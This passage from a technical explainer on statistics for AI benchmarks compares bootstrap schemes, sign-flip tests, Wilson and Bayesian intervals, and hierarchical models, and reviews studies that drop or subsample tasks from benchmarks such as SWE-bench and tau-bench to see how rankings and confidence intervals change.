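A large number of resamples can also hide how much the result depends on a single task. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resampled its tasks 10,000 times to see which of several model designs came first. TGTree came first in 52% of the resamples and Pause-2 in 42%. Without the reading test BoolQ, TGTree's share fell to 27% and Pause-2's rose to 67%.

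### Redrawing items, tasks or both

So far the evaluator has redrawn whole tasks, but there are two other ways to resample the same data. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021), which describes a statistics package, explains the choice with pupils in schools. If the schools were fixed and the pupils sampled, the analyst should redraw only pupils. If the schools were sampled and every pupil observed, the analyst should redraw only schools. If both were sampled, the paper recommends redrawing both. Applied to the five tasks of 20 items, the three schemes give these results:

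| Scheme | What the evaluator redraws | Target | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-task | Items inside each of the five tasks | Fixed battery, with new items | 4.6 points | 51% to 69% |
| Task-level | Whole tasks with all their items | Task population | 7.3 points | 46% to 74% |
| Hierarchical | Tasks, then items inside each drawn task | Task population | 8.7 points | 43% to 77% |
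| t interval, for comparison | Nothing | Task population | 8.2 points | 37% to 83% |

The *within-task bootstrap* holds the tasks fixed, so it suits only the fixed-battery target. To hold the items fixed as well, an evaluator should redraw only the repeated runs of each item. Narrowness bias then depends on the number of runs per item, not the number of items. Hesterberg encountered this problem in a survey of welfare cheating by the UK's Department of Work and Pensions, which had only two people in each sampling group. The bootstrap standard error was about 71% of the correct value, and the shortfall is the same for a benchmark with two runs per item.

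The *task-level bootstrap* estimates uncertainty for the task-population target. Like the t interval, it needs no second stage for item and run noise, because the task scores already contain both. In the example, about a third of the variance among the five scores comes from having only 20 items per task.

The *hierarchical bootstrap* counts that noise twice. The observed scores are more spread out than the tasks' true scores, since each one includes some luck, and redrawing the items adds a second portion of luck on top. With n items per task, the variance of a resampled task score is roughly

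between-task variance + within-task variance / n + within-task variance / n × (n − 1)/n,

where the last term is the surplus. The same holds for runs when each task is a single item. With only one run per task the surplus is zero, since there is nothing else to draw.

Theory favors resampling whole tasks, without also resampling the items within them, even when the designers sampled both. *Bootstrap of means under stratified sampling* (2007) found that resampling whole groups gives the overall mean and its variance their usual statistical properties. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) also recommends resampling only whole groups, because resampling within a group can pick the same observation twice, which makes the group's members look more alike than they are.

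With 80 tasks of 10 items, the surplus widens the interval from ±5.5 to about ±6.2 points. The effect is stronger in a paired comparison, where item noise makes up more of the total. In the previous section's comparison on 80 tasks, the surplus would widen the interval from ±4.9 to about ±6.4 points. It can never widen an interval by more than 41%.

With 8 tasks of 100 items each, the surplus is tiny, and the hierarchical interval is about ±13.7 points when it should be ±17. In intermediate cases, the surplus and the narrowness can cancel. Anglin's simulations of texts grouped by writer found the hierarchical bootstrap too cautious with about three texts per writer, but more accurate than the task-level bootstrap with about thirty. For 20 writers with 30 texts each, the two errors are within 1% of each other by the formulas above. This accuracy would not carry over to a battery with a different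 number of tasks or items.

When a benchmark has more than two levels, the evaluator must decide which to hold fixed. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built a benchmark of 15 imitation smartphone apps with 387 scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. They hold the apps fixed because they chose them deliberately. Within each app they redraw the scenarios, then the configurations (the stored data, visual theme and starting screen), then the runs. The interval therefore covers new scenarios in these 15 apps, but not new apps. In their simulation, leaving out the scenario level made the intervals far too narrow.

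The order of resampling also matters. *GraSP* (2026), a paper on how agents combine skills, compared two methods over three runs of the same tasks. Its bootstrap draws three runs first and then draws tasks within each of them. The description suggests that it draws the tasks separately for each run. If so, the effects of task choice partly average out across the runs, and the bootstrap captures only about a third of the variance due to the choice of tasks. In a real repetition with new tasks, all three runs would share the same tasks, so these effects would not average out. Drawing tasks first and keeping all three runs of each avoids the problem.

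### Repairs to the percentile interval

An analyst can remove the narrowness bias by drawing M − 1 tasks in each resample instead of M. This does not correct the multiplier, so with five tasks the interval would still be only 71% as wide as the t interval.

Hesterberg's *expanded percentile interval* corrects both faults by moving the cutoffs outwards. Instead of 2.5% of the resampled averages at each end, it cuts off 0.1% with five tasks, 0.86% with 10 and 1.6% with 20. For the five scores in the example, the interval runs from 38% to 79%, close to the t interval. Its lower end is the average of a resample with four copies of the worst task and one of the second worst, so it depends on two scores. With three tasks, the ordinary interval already runs from the lowest score to the highest, and the expanded interval cannot go beyond them, so it is no wider. Hesterberg found that the expanded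 interval's coverage was still poor at a sample size of five, though on exponential data it was better than the t interval's at sample sizes of seven or more.

The *bootstrap-t* goes back to the idea behind the t interval but replaces the standard multiplier with one estimated from the data. For each resample, the analyst computes

t* = (resample average − original average) / standard error of the resample.

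The method then multiplies the original standard error by the 2.5% and 97.5% points of these values and subtracts each result from the average, so the upper point sets the lower end of the interval. In the example, the points are −2.9 and 3.8, and the interval runs from 29% to 84%. It extends further below the average than above it because the 35% task is furthest from the average. In Hesterberg's tests, this method had the best overall coverage on both bell-shaped and exponential data.

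With few tasks, the bootstrap-t can fail because it divides by each resample's standard error, which may be very small or zero. A resample with four copies of the 80% task and one of the 75% task has a standard error of one point and a t* of 19. If all the draws hit the same task, the standard error is zero and t* is undefined. This happens in 0.16% of resamples with five tasks and in 11% with three, so the method breaks down with three tasks.

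The *BCa interval* (bias-corrected and accelerated) also moves the cutoffs. It adjusts them for the share of resampled averages below the original score and for skewness, which the analyst estimates by leaving out each task in turn. It does not correct for narrowness or for the multiplier, so it is poorly suited to small batteries. On the five scores it is 28 or 29 points wide, depending on how the analyst treats ties, compared with 28 for the ordinary percentile interval and 46 for the t interval.

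### Flipping signs instead of redrawing tasks

An analyst comparing two systems can use a test that keeps every task. If there is no real difference between the systems, either could have had either score on each task, so a lead of 10 points on a task was as likely as a deficit of 10. The analyst averages the task differences under every possible combination of plus and minus signs. The *p-value* is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

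*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) explains that this sign-flip test keeps its stated error rate at any sample size, as long as the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no real effect. In the first section's example, system A led system B by an average of 7.5 points on eight tasks. Those eight differences allow 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns, and 76 of them produce an average at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 76/256, or 0.30.

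With five tasks there are only 32 patterns of signs. Even if A wins every task, the all-positive and all-negative patterns are both as extreme as the observed result, so the p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, whether A wins by one point or by fifty. This two-sided test needs at least six tasks to reach significance at the 5% level.

The same arithmetic applies to confidence intervals. An analyst can build one by subtracting a hypothesized lead from every task's difference, running the test, and repeating this for other leads. The interval contains every lead that the test does not reject. With five tasks, the test cannot reject any lead at the 5% level, so the 95% interval is infinitely wide. The highest confidence level that gives a finite interval is 93.75%, and that interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest.

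The symmetry condition can also fail. If A beats B narrowly on most tasks and loses badly on a few, the true average difference may be zero even though the differences are not symmetric. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that such tests often remain approximately valid in large samples, but that gives little assurance with five tasks.

Economists use a relative of this test for regression models, which an evaluator might need to adjust for differences in task length or scaffold. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) recommends the *wild cluster bootstrap* in nearly all such cases. The analyst fits the model on the assumption of no effect and takes the residuals, the gaps between the actual results and the fitted ones. The analyst then multiplies all of a task's residuals by the same random sign and recomputes the t statistic. Every task appears exactly once in each resample,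 whereas redrawing whole tasks can leave out a large task or include it several times.

For a simple comparison on tasks of equal size, this is the sign-flip test again, with 32 patterns for five tasks. Analysts have to be careful with ties, because the guide's p-value formula counts only statistics strictly larger than the observed one. When one system wins all five tasks, that formula would give a p-value of zero instead of 0.0625. The guide also describes a version with six possible multipliers instead of two, which raises the number of patterns to 6⁵ = 7,776. This allows smaller p-values, but they are approximate, because the exact guarantee covers only sign changes. The method also becomes less reliable when clusters are fewer or more unequal.

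Clustered standard errors can also be unreliable when tasks are unequal, even with the t multiplier. MacKinnon and colleagues write that they can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favorable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavorable ones. In *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) get better results from the *cluster jackknife*, which leaves out each cluster in turn and measures how much the estimate changes. For the plain average of equally weighted tasks, the jackknife gives exactly the standard error that the t interval uses. An evaluator averaging a few such tasks can therefore use the t interval without resampling.

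## Simulation tests of interval methods on small batteries

The t interval and the bootstrap rely on assumptions that benchmark data rarely meet. For example, the t interval assumes that task scores follow a bell curve, but a task with a single pass-or-fail item can only score 0 or 1. Statisticians therefore test interval methods on simulated data, where they know the true value.

### How a coverage experiment works

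Suppose a system has a true success rate of 90% and takes a battery of eight tasks, each a single pass-or-fail item. A computer draws eight random results at that rate, computes a 95% interval from them, and records whether the interval contains 90%. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of intervals that contain 90% is an estimate of the method's coverage.

With only eight items, we can calculate an interval's coverage exactly. The *normal-theory interval* is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. This system passes all eight items 43% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true score. The interval also misses when the system passes four items or fewer, which is rare. Its coverage is therefore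 56%.

Coverage depends on the true rate, so a thorough experiment tries many rates.

### Independent pass-or-fail items

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran such an experiment with benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent items. For each size they drew 100 true success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated 200 datasets at each rate, 80,000 in all. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, coverage varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

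Besides the normal-theory interval and the percentile bootstrap, they tested three methods designed for pass-or-fail data:

- The *Wilson interval* contains every success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that the system would have at that rate.
- The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. It leaves out a rate only if a result as high as the observed one, or as low, would have a probability below 2.5% at that rate.
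- The *Beta interval* is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution of how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If all rates are equally plausible at first, S successes in N items lead to a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

The paper presents most of its coverage results as graphs. The coverage figures in this table come from an exact calculation that uses the same set-up and weights every possible result by its probability.

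| Method | Interval for 0 successes in 8 | Coverage, 3 items | Coverage, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal theory | 0% to 0% | 50% | 77% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 50% | 78% |
| Wilson | 0% to 32% | 96% | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 37% | 99% | 98% |
| Beta, even prior | 0.3% to 34% | 95% | 95% |

Much of the failure of the normal-theory and bootstrap intervals comes from datasets where the model gets every item right or every item wrong, because the interval then has zero width. If all success rates are equally likely, so is every number of successes from 0 to N, and this happens in 2/(N + 1) of datasets, which is half of those with 3 items, 18% with 10 and 2% with 100. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with 100 items, 95% normal-theory intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson or Beta interval over the Clopper-Pearson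 interval, which is wider than it needs to be.

The case of no successes in eight tasks shows how the Wilson interval avoids the problem. The observed score is 0, so a success rate p belongs in the interval if

p ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / 8 ).

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ 0.48 × (1 − p), so p can be at most 0.48/1.48, or 32%. The zero-width interval would rule out a rate of 20%, although a system with that success rate fails all eight tasks about one time in six.

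Such results occur in practice. On a 20-question tool-use test from LangChain, a software company, some models' normal-theory intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the range of possible scores. With 20 questions, an interval extends beyond that range whenever a model has one to three successes or one to three failures. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults on AIME 2025 II, a 15-problem mathematics competition.

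They also simulated comparisons between two models. When both models took the same items, every non-Bayesian method they tested fell well short of its stated coverage on small datasets. When the models' results were independent, t intervals had better coverage than normal-theory intervals, but the t intervals were more than 100 points wide on the smallest datasets. An interval for the odds ratio based on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, was infinitely wide in 43.5% of datasets with 3 items and 17% of those with 10.

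### Items grouped into tasks

The Wilson interval works for eight tasks only because each task has a single item. If a system fails all 100 items in each of eight tasks, a Wilson interval that treats the 800 items as independent has an upper limit of 0.5%. That limit would be reasonable if results within a task were independent. But if the system tends to pass or fail whole tasks, the results amount to eight independent failures, and the upper limit should be close to 32%.

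Bowyer and colleagues ran another simulation with items grouped into tasks. They drew the system's overall success rate θ, then drew each task's success rate from a Beta distribution with mean θ. The spread of the task rates around θ depends on a parameter d, which they drew from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The share of total variance between tasks is 1/(1 + d), so a small d means that success rates vary widely across tasks.

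Methods that ignored the grouping, including Wilson and Clopper-Pearson, performed badly. Intervals based on clustered standard errors also had inadequate coverage on small datasets. Only intervals from a Bayesian model of the grouped data had about the right coverage at every sample size. To compute each of these intervals, the researchers drew 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, weighted each pair by how well it explained the results, and took the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ.

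The paper says its authors know of no readily available *frequentist* method (one that uses no prior) designed for data like these. But an evaluator can calculate a t interval from the task averages, as in the previous two sections, and the clustered simulation did not test it. The simulation therefore shows that the Bayesian model does better than normal-theory and bootstrap intervals, but not that it does better than this simple alternative.

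### Matched and mismatched priors

The main simulations favor the Bayesian methods because they draw the true success rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian model uses as its prior. In that case, a 95% Bayesian interval is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true value in exactly 95% of datasets on average, so the Beta row in the table confirms only that the software works.

The paper's checks with mismatched priors are therefore more informative. The Bayesian model still assumed that all success rates were equally likely, but the true rates came from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%. In other runs, the researchers fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%. With independent items, the mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide on small datasets, but this excess width shrank quickly as items were added. With grouped items, the Bayesian intervals' coverage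 stayed close to ideal, while the other methods performed poorly. A wrong prior for the overall success rate is therefore a fairly mild problem, and it often makes the intervals too wide rather than too narrow.

However, these checks changed only the distribution of the overall rate. In the grouped simulations, the researchers still drew d from the distribution that the Bayesian model assumed, even when they fixed the overall rate. They never tested what happens when the model's assumption about variation between tasks is wrong, and in a small battery that assumption affects the interval far more than the one about the overall rate.

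### When normal-theory errors are good enough

Miller recommends normal-theory standard errors for any benchmark with "a large number of questions" and considers the bootstrap unnecessary there unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal-theory intervals work with thousands of items. They don't recommend the bootstrap for an ordinary average either, because it fails on small benchmarks.

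The disagreement is mainly about what counts as "large". Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a threshold, because it depends on the case, and argue that evaluators should always use the safer methods since they are just as easy to apply. This is hard to dispute for a single pass rate, although the gain is small on a medium-sized benchmark. If a model solves 139 of the 164 problems in the programming test HumanEval, the normal-theory interval runs from 79% to 90% and the Wilson interval from 78% to 89%, a difference too small to affect any sensible decision.

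Grouping matters much more. When the target is the task population, a benchmark with 800 items in eight tasks is small by either paper's standard, and even Miller's clustered formula gives too narrow an interval.

### Many runs on a fixed set of games

In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, researchers often report bootstrap intervals that hold the tasks fixed. This practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). A run in this field means training a system from scratch and then testing it. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari video games can take more than 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor, so papers usually report only 3 to 10 runs per game.

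Their *stratified bootstrap* is a within-task bootstrap that resamples runs separately for each game. They tested its coverage on real results instead of simulated ones. They trained one algorithm 200 times on each of 26 games and treated the score over all 200 runs as the true score. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how many of the resulting 95% intervals contained that score. The percentile version gave good coverage with about 10 or more runs per game, but its intervals were too narrow with 3.

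Narrowness bias explains this result. Resampling three runs per game shrinks the standard error to 82% of its correct value (a factor of √(2/3)), and adding games doesn't fix this. For a plain average over many games, coverage should be about 89% with 3 runs and 94% with 10. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the BCa interval, which has better theoretical properties, but found it less effective than the percentile interval with so few runs.

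"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the average with the *interquartile mean*, which pools the runs from all games, discards the highest and lowest quarter of the scores, and averages the rest. On one Atari game, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level, enough to dominate an ordinary average over 55 games. The median avoids this problem, but it can stay the same even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games. On a 26-game benchmark, the median also needed 50 to 100 runs for a reliable estimate, far more than the interquartile mean.

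The interquartile mean is less suitable for a battery of eight tasks. If scores differ much more between tasks than between runs, it is the average of the middle four tasks. A system could then improve greatly on its two worst tasks without changing its composite score, as long as they remained the two worst.

The good coverage with 10 runs applies only to the fixed-battery target, because every simulated repetition used the same 26 games. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, using a benchmark with 55 games. The intervals became much wider because performance varies greatly from game to game.

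### Forty tasks can still be too few

In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested intervals for comparing agent workflows, such as a basic agent and one that also plans and checks its work. In simulations with 40 independent tasks, normal-theory 95% intervals contained the true value 92.2% to 92.8% of the time. In a later test with new random seeds, this coverage was 90.55% to 93.5%. With 1,000 or more tasks, it was close to 95%.

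These figures cover ten comparisons at once, and a repetition counts as a success only if all ten intervals contain the true value. For a single comparison on 40 tasks with bell-shaped differences, using 1.96 instead of the t multiplier would reduce coverage only to about 94%. Ten simultaneous intervals require multipliers from further out in the tails, where the normal and t distributions differ more. A rough calculation with ten independent comparisons gives about 92%, so the missing t correction could account for most of the shortfall. When Xu and colleagues used t multipliers and divided the permitted error among the ten comparisons, coverage rose to between 96.4% and 97.55%, slightly more than necessary.

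Their method also uses different tasks to choose the best workflow and to measure its lead. In a trial on 80 customer-service tasks, the workflow they chose on the first 40 led by 3.75 points on those tasks, or three extra successes in 80 runs. On the other 40 tasks, its lead was zero.

Coverage can be much worse with fewer groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew small benchmarks from two large sets of real results. One was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. The other was SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software-repair tasks come from 12 code repositories. For each draw, Qiu computed a bootstrap interval by resampling whole templates or repositories, then checked whether the interval contained the score on the full set.

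| Small benchmark | Coverage of the bootstrap interval |
|---|---|
| 100 problems from 50 templates | 97% |
| 100 problems from 20 templates | 93% |
| 100 problems from 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 repairs from 8 repositories | 91% |
| 40 repairs from 4 repositories | 82% |
| 40 repairs from 2 repositories | 53% |
| 40 repairs from 1 repository | 0% |

With a single repository, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. Coverage with 10 templates is lower than the roughly 90% that the previous section's theory predicts for ten groups. Qiu divided the templates among three difficulty levels, which left only three or four to redraw at each level.

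### Hierarchical models and partial pooling

The Bayesian model for grouped items is an example of a *hierarchical model*, which estimates each task's success rate together with the spread of those rates across tasks. Such a model produces *partial pooling*, in which each task's estimate moves part of the way towards the overall average. In the simplest version,

pooled estimate = average + w × (task score − average),

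where the weight w is the between-task variance divided by the sum of the between-task variance and the noise variance of one task's score.

The five 20-item tasks in the previous section had scores of 35%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 80%. About a third of the variance among these scores is noise from having so few items per task, so w is about two-thirds. The pooled estimates are 43%, 53%, 60%, 70% and 73%. The lowest score moves up because it probably reflects some bad luck as well as a hard task. With 100 items per task, w would be about 0.9 and the scores would hardly move.

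Pooling helps an analyst decide which tasks to study, because it discounts extreme scores based on little data. It does not make the composite score more precise here, since the average of the five pooled estimates is still 60%. The uncertainty about other tasks still comes from having seen only five.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) offer a framework and software for fitting such models in *HiBayES*. Their models work on the log-odds scale, so predicted success rates stay between 0% and 100%. The models can also include several levels, such as repeated runs within items and items within subject areas. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they expect partial pooling to keep the estimates stable.

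This recommendation needs a qualification, because 20 data points can be divided among tasks in very different ways. If an evaluator has three results on each of 30 tasks, the model can estimate the typical spread from all 30 and use it to stabilize each task's estimate. With 20 results on only three tasks, it has little data for estimating the spread. The t interval is exact at any sample size when the scores follow a bell curve, although Luettgau and colleagues describe t-tests as strictly valid only for large amounts of data. Their description is true of normal-theory intervals.

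In a NIST report, Keller and colleagues applied a closely related method, *generalized linear mixed models*, to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. According to NIST's summary, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which can be checked with the mixed model.

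The mixed models also separate kinds of variation that an average hides. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the AI models answered each table question more consistently from run to run, but their success varied more between questions. An analyst would therefore study the harder questions on the table task and look for unstable reasoning on the logic task. All three benchmarks have about 200 questions or more, so the narrower intervals don't show how a mixed model would perform on a battery of eight tasks.

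### The prior on the spread between tasks

A Bayesian hierarchical model needs a prior for the between-task spread as well as for the average. With only a handful of tasks, the prior for the spread can determine most of the interval's width, but its influence shrinks quickly as tasks are added.

Suppose the task scores follow a bell curve and their observed standard deviation is 18.4 points, as in the five-task example. An analyst gives a prior guess about the spread as much weight as five task scores. The table shows the 95% interval for two such guesses, along with the t interval, which uses no guess.

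| Tasks | Guess of 10 points | No guess (t interval) | Guess of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±19 | ±46 | ±38 |
| 5 | ±15 | ±23 | ±26 |
| 80 | ±4.0 | ±4.1 | ±4.2 |

With 80 tasks, the prior guess about the spread hardly affects the interval. With five tasks, a guess of 30 points gives an interval about 70% wider than a guess of 10 does from the same scores. The guess of 10 gives an interval from 45% to 75%, almost as narrow as the percentile bootstrap's. With three tasks, even a guess of 30 points gives a narrower interval than the t method, because the t multiplier for three tasks is very large and any prior information about the spread reduces it.

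Bowyer and colleagues' grouped simulation uses a prior under which tasks tend to differ a great deal. In half of the batteries it generates, at least 59% of the variance lies between tasks. The running example, in which this share is 16%, would be among the 0.5% of batteries with the most uniform tasks. If the scores on eight large tasks had the example's 20-point spread, this prior would raise the best estimate of the spread to about 26 points and widen the interval. With 80 tasks, the estimate would be about 21 points.

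Real benchmarks differ too much for one default prior to suit them all. For the model that Qiu tested on GSM-Symbolic, about three-quarters of the variance lay between templates, which fits the simulation's prior well. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical share of variance between repositories was 3.4%, and the prior gives almost no probability to a share that small.

An evaluator can instead estimate the spread from earlier results. Qiu used 15 questions outside the test to estimate the share of variance between templates, then multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For 100 problems from 10 templates, this made the interval about 2.8 times as wide. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% across the benchmarks with few templates. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the public results of ten earlier systems, and coverage was 94% to 95% even for 40 repairs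 from a single repository. Using three systems worked nearly as well.

The borrowed value can still be wrong for a particular system. Across the SWE-bench submissions, the share of variance between repositories ranged from 0.7% at the 5th percentile to 7.3% at the 95th. The correction also failed for a different score, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was only 76% with 10 templates. A new benchmark has no earlier results to borrow from, so its designers would have to run a pilot. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation itself. Qiu concludes that a pilot is worth running only if its estimate will be used in many later evaluations.

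## What happens when tasks are dropped from completed benchmarks

Researchers can use simulations to check an interval against a known true value, but simulated scores may not resemble those of real systems. They can also use completed benchmarks for which every system's result on every task is public. They drop some tasks or change the weights, then see how much the scores and rankings shift.

This design tests how well a subset agrees with the full benchmark, which is itself only a sample of the tasks it stands for. If an evaluator draws m tasks at random from a battery of M, the standard error of the subset's average, as an estimate of the full battery's average, is

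(standard deviation of task scores / √m) × √(1 − m/M).

The second factor is the *finite population correction*, which falls to zero when the subset contains every task. In the earlier example with 80 tasks of 10 items, the observed task scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points. The average over half of those tasks would estimate the full average with a standard error of 2.8 points. But the full average also has a standard error of 2.8 points as an estimate of the average over the task population, and dropping tasks cannot measure that error.

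### Replaying agent benchmarks with fewer tasks

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* applies this design to comparisons between pairs of systems. It uses public results from SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified (software repair), AppWorld (operating apps by writing code) and tau-bench (customer service). For each pair, the study went through the tasks in at least 500 different orders. After every 5% of the tasks, it checked whether the results so far supported the same conclusion as the full benchmark.

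At each point there are three possible outcomes: system A is better, system A is not better, or the comparison stays unresolved. The main decision rule draws bootstrap resamples of the revealed tasks and gives a verdict only if at most 5% of them point the other way. A share of the tasks counts as enough if it meets all of these targets:

- The verdict is wrong in at most 5% of the cases where A is better on the full benchmark, and in at most 5% of those where it is not.
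- In at most 5% of cases does a verdict come before the revealed tasks include every group, such as each code repository, in roughly its proper proportion. The study calls this requirement coverage, but it has nothing to do with the coverage of a confidence interval.
- At most 25% of comparisons stay unresolved.

The table shows the smallest share of tasks that met the targets, depending on how large a lead A needs to count as better.

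| Benchmark | Systems | Tasks | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 18 | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 4 | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 24 | 300 | over 95% | 55% | 35% |

On the two SWE-bench sets, the problem was unresolved comparisons, not wrong verdicts. When a lead of any size counted, revealing a quarter of the tasks left 56% of comparisons unresolved on Lite and 94% on Verified. On Lite, 27% were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks revealed.

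This last figure partly reflects the decision rule. The bootstrap treats the revealed tasks as a sample from an unlimited population, although only 15 of Lite's 300 tasks are still hidden at that point. By the formula above, the uncertainty about the full benchmark's verdict is only 22% of what the bootstrap implies. Many of the open comparisons are therefore probably between systems so close that even the whole benchmark couldn't establish which is better on the task population. The rule was also stricter than the targets required. In a check with different numbers of resamples, the highest rate of wrong verdicts was 1.4%.

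The requirement about groups also affects how many tasks are needed. When each Lite repository could fall one task short of its quota, 75% of the tasks was enough. On Verified, the requirement probably explains most of the comparisons left unresolved at a quarter of the tasks (125), because one system leads by more than 10 points in 54 of the 78 pairs, and 125 tasks should often be enough to establish a lead that large.

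Requiring a larger lead makes the decision easier on Lite because near-ties can then be settled. A modest number of tasks can show that neither of two almost level systems leads by 10 points, even if it remains unclear which is ahead.

The percentages therefore depend on the decision rule as well as the benchmark, so an evaluator shouldn't apply them elsewhere. They don't justify very small sets of tasks either. AppWorld's 15% is 88 tasks, and tau-bench, which needed the fewest tasks of the four benchmarks, needed 70.

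Running the cheapest tasks first worked badly on tau-bench. The cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it never included the three service domains in the right proportions. With a forced verdict, this order missed four of the five cases in which one system led by more than 5 points.

### Redundant benchmarks and redundant tasks

Dropping a task should matter little if another task ranks systems the same way. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, looked for such overlap in 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They tested 16 systems (eight models, each with two scaffolds). They used *principal component analysis*, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of scores. One component, which they interpret as general capability, explained 67.1% of the variance across benchmarks, but the first component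 across individual tasks explained only 32.0%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the tasks have a richer structure than benchmark averages show. Some of that extra structure must be noise, though, because each task score came from three runs, whereas a typical benchmark score averaged about a hundred tasks. Sixteen systems built on eight models are also a small sample for inferring how thousands of tasks are related.

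Shi and colleagues also found that three tasks per benchmark were enough to reproduce the ranking of the 16 systems, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). However, they picked the three tasks that best matched each benchmark's average, using the same 16 systems that they then ranked. The designer of a new benchmark has no such results, so the finding gives only limited support for very small batteries. Even with this advantage, the correlation was only 0.75 on CyberGym, a computer-security benchmark with more varied tasks.

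A benchmark can have redundant tasks and still be hard to replace. A single component explained 78% of the variance among tasks in ResearchCodeBench, which tests writing code from research papers, and 70% in FinanceAgent, so an evaluator could probably run fewer tasks from either and lose little. But these two benchmarks' scores were also the hardest to predict from the other benchmarks, with typical errors of 22 and 20 points, compared with about 6 points for the median benchmark. Dropping either benchmark entirely would therefore lose information that the others don't provide. This fits the earlier finding by Hardy and colleagues that spreading tasks over more benchmarks raises reliability more than adding tasks to one.

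Shi and colleagues also cut their collection by inspecting tasks. They kept the 1,311 tasks that three leading models mostly failed, then used a language model and human reviewers to check them for faults. The reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. The final set, Harbor-Index, has 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks. This selection makes each failure more informative, but the composite score is imprecise. The best system passed 23 tasks and the runner-up passed 17, and the 95% interval for the best system's pass rate is about ±10 percentage points.

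Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarize redundancy in one number, the *effective dimensionality*. If λᵢ is the variance along component i, it is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

The result is 1 if one component explains everything and k if k components contribute equally. It was 1.7 for the six test scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

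MMLU-Pro looked like a safe test to drop, yet the overall leader fell to fourth place without it, although about 97% of all pairs of models kept their order. A correlation across thousands of models mostly reflects the large differences between weak and strong ones, so it is a poor measure of the small differences at the top. Sha and Zhao also tried 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights were kept close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of the sets.

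### Predicting a large benchmark from a few items

An evaluator can also try to predict the missing results from the pattern of earlier ones. An early example for language models is tinyBenchmarks, from 2024. It grouped items on which earlier models had succeeded and failed in similar ways, and tested a new model on representative items from the groups. It also used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. A common version gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ and a discrimination α, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones:

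probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ))).

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, extended this approach to many tasks at once. Their dataset, WILD, contains 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They described each model by several abilities instead of one and chose each new item based on the model's previous answers. The method predicted a model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points after 16 items and less than 6 after 128. About 3 points of this error are unavoidable because the actual score on each task was measured with only 128 items.

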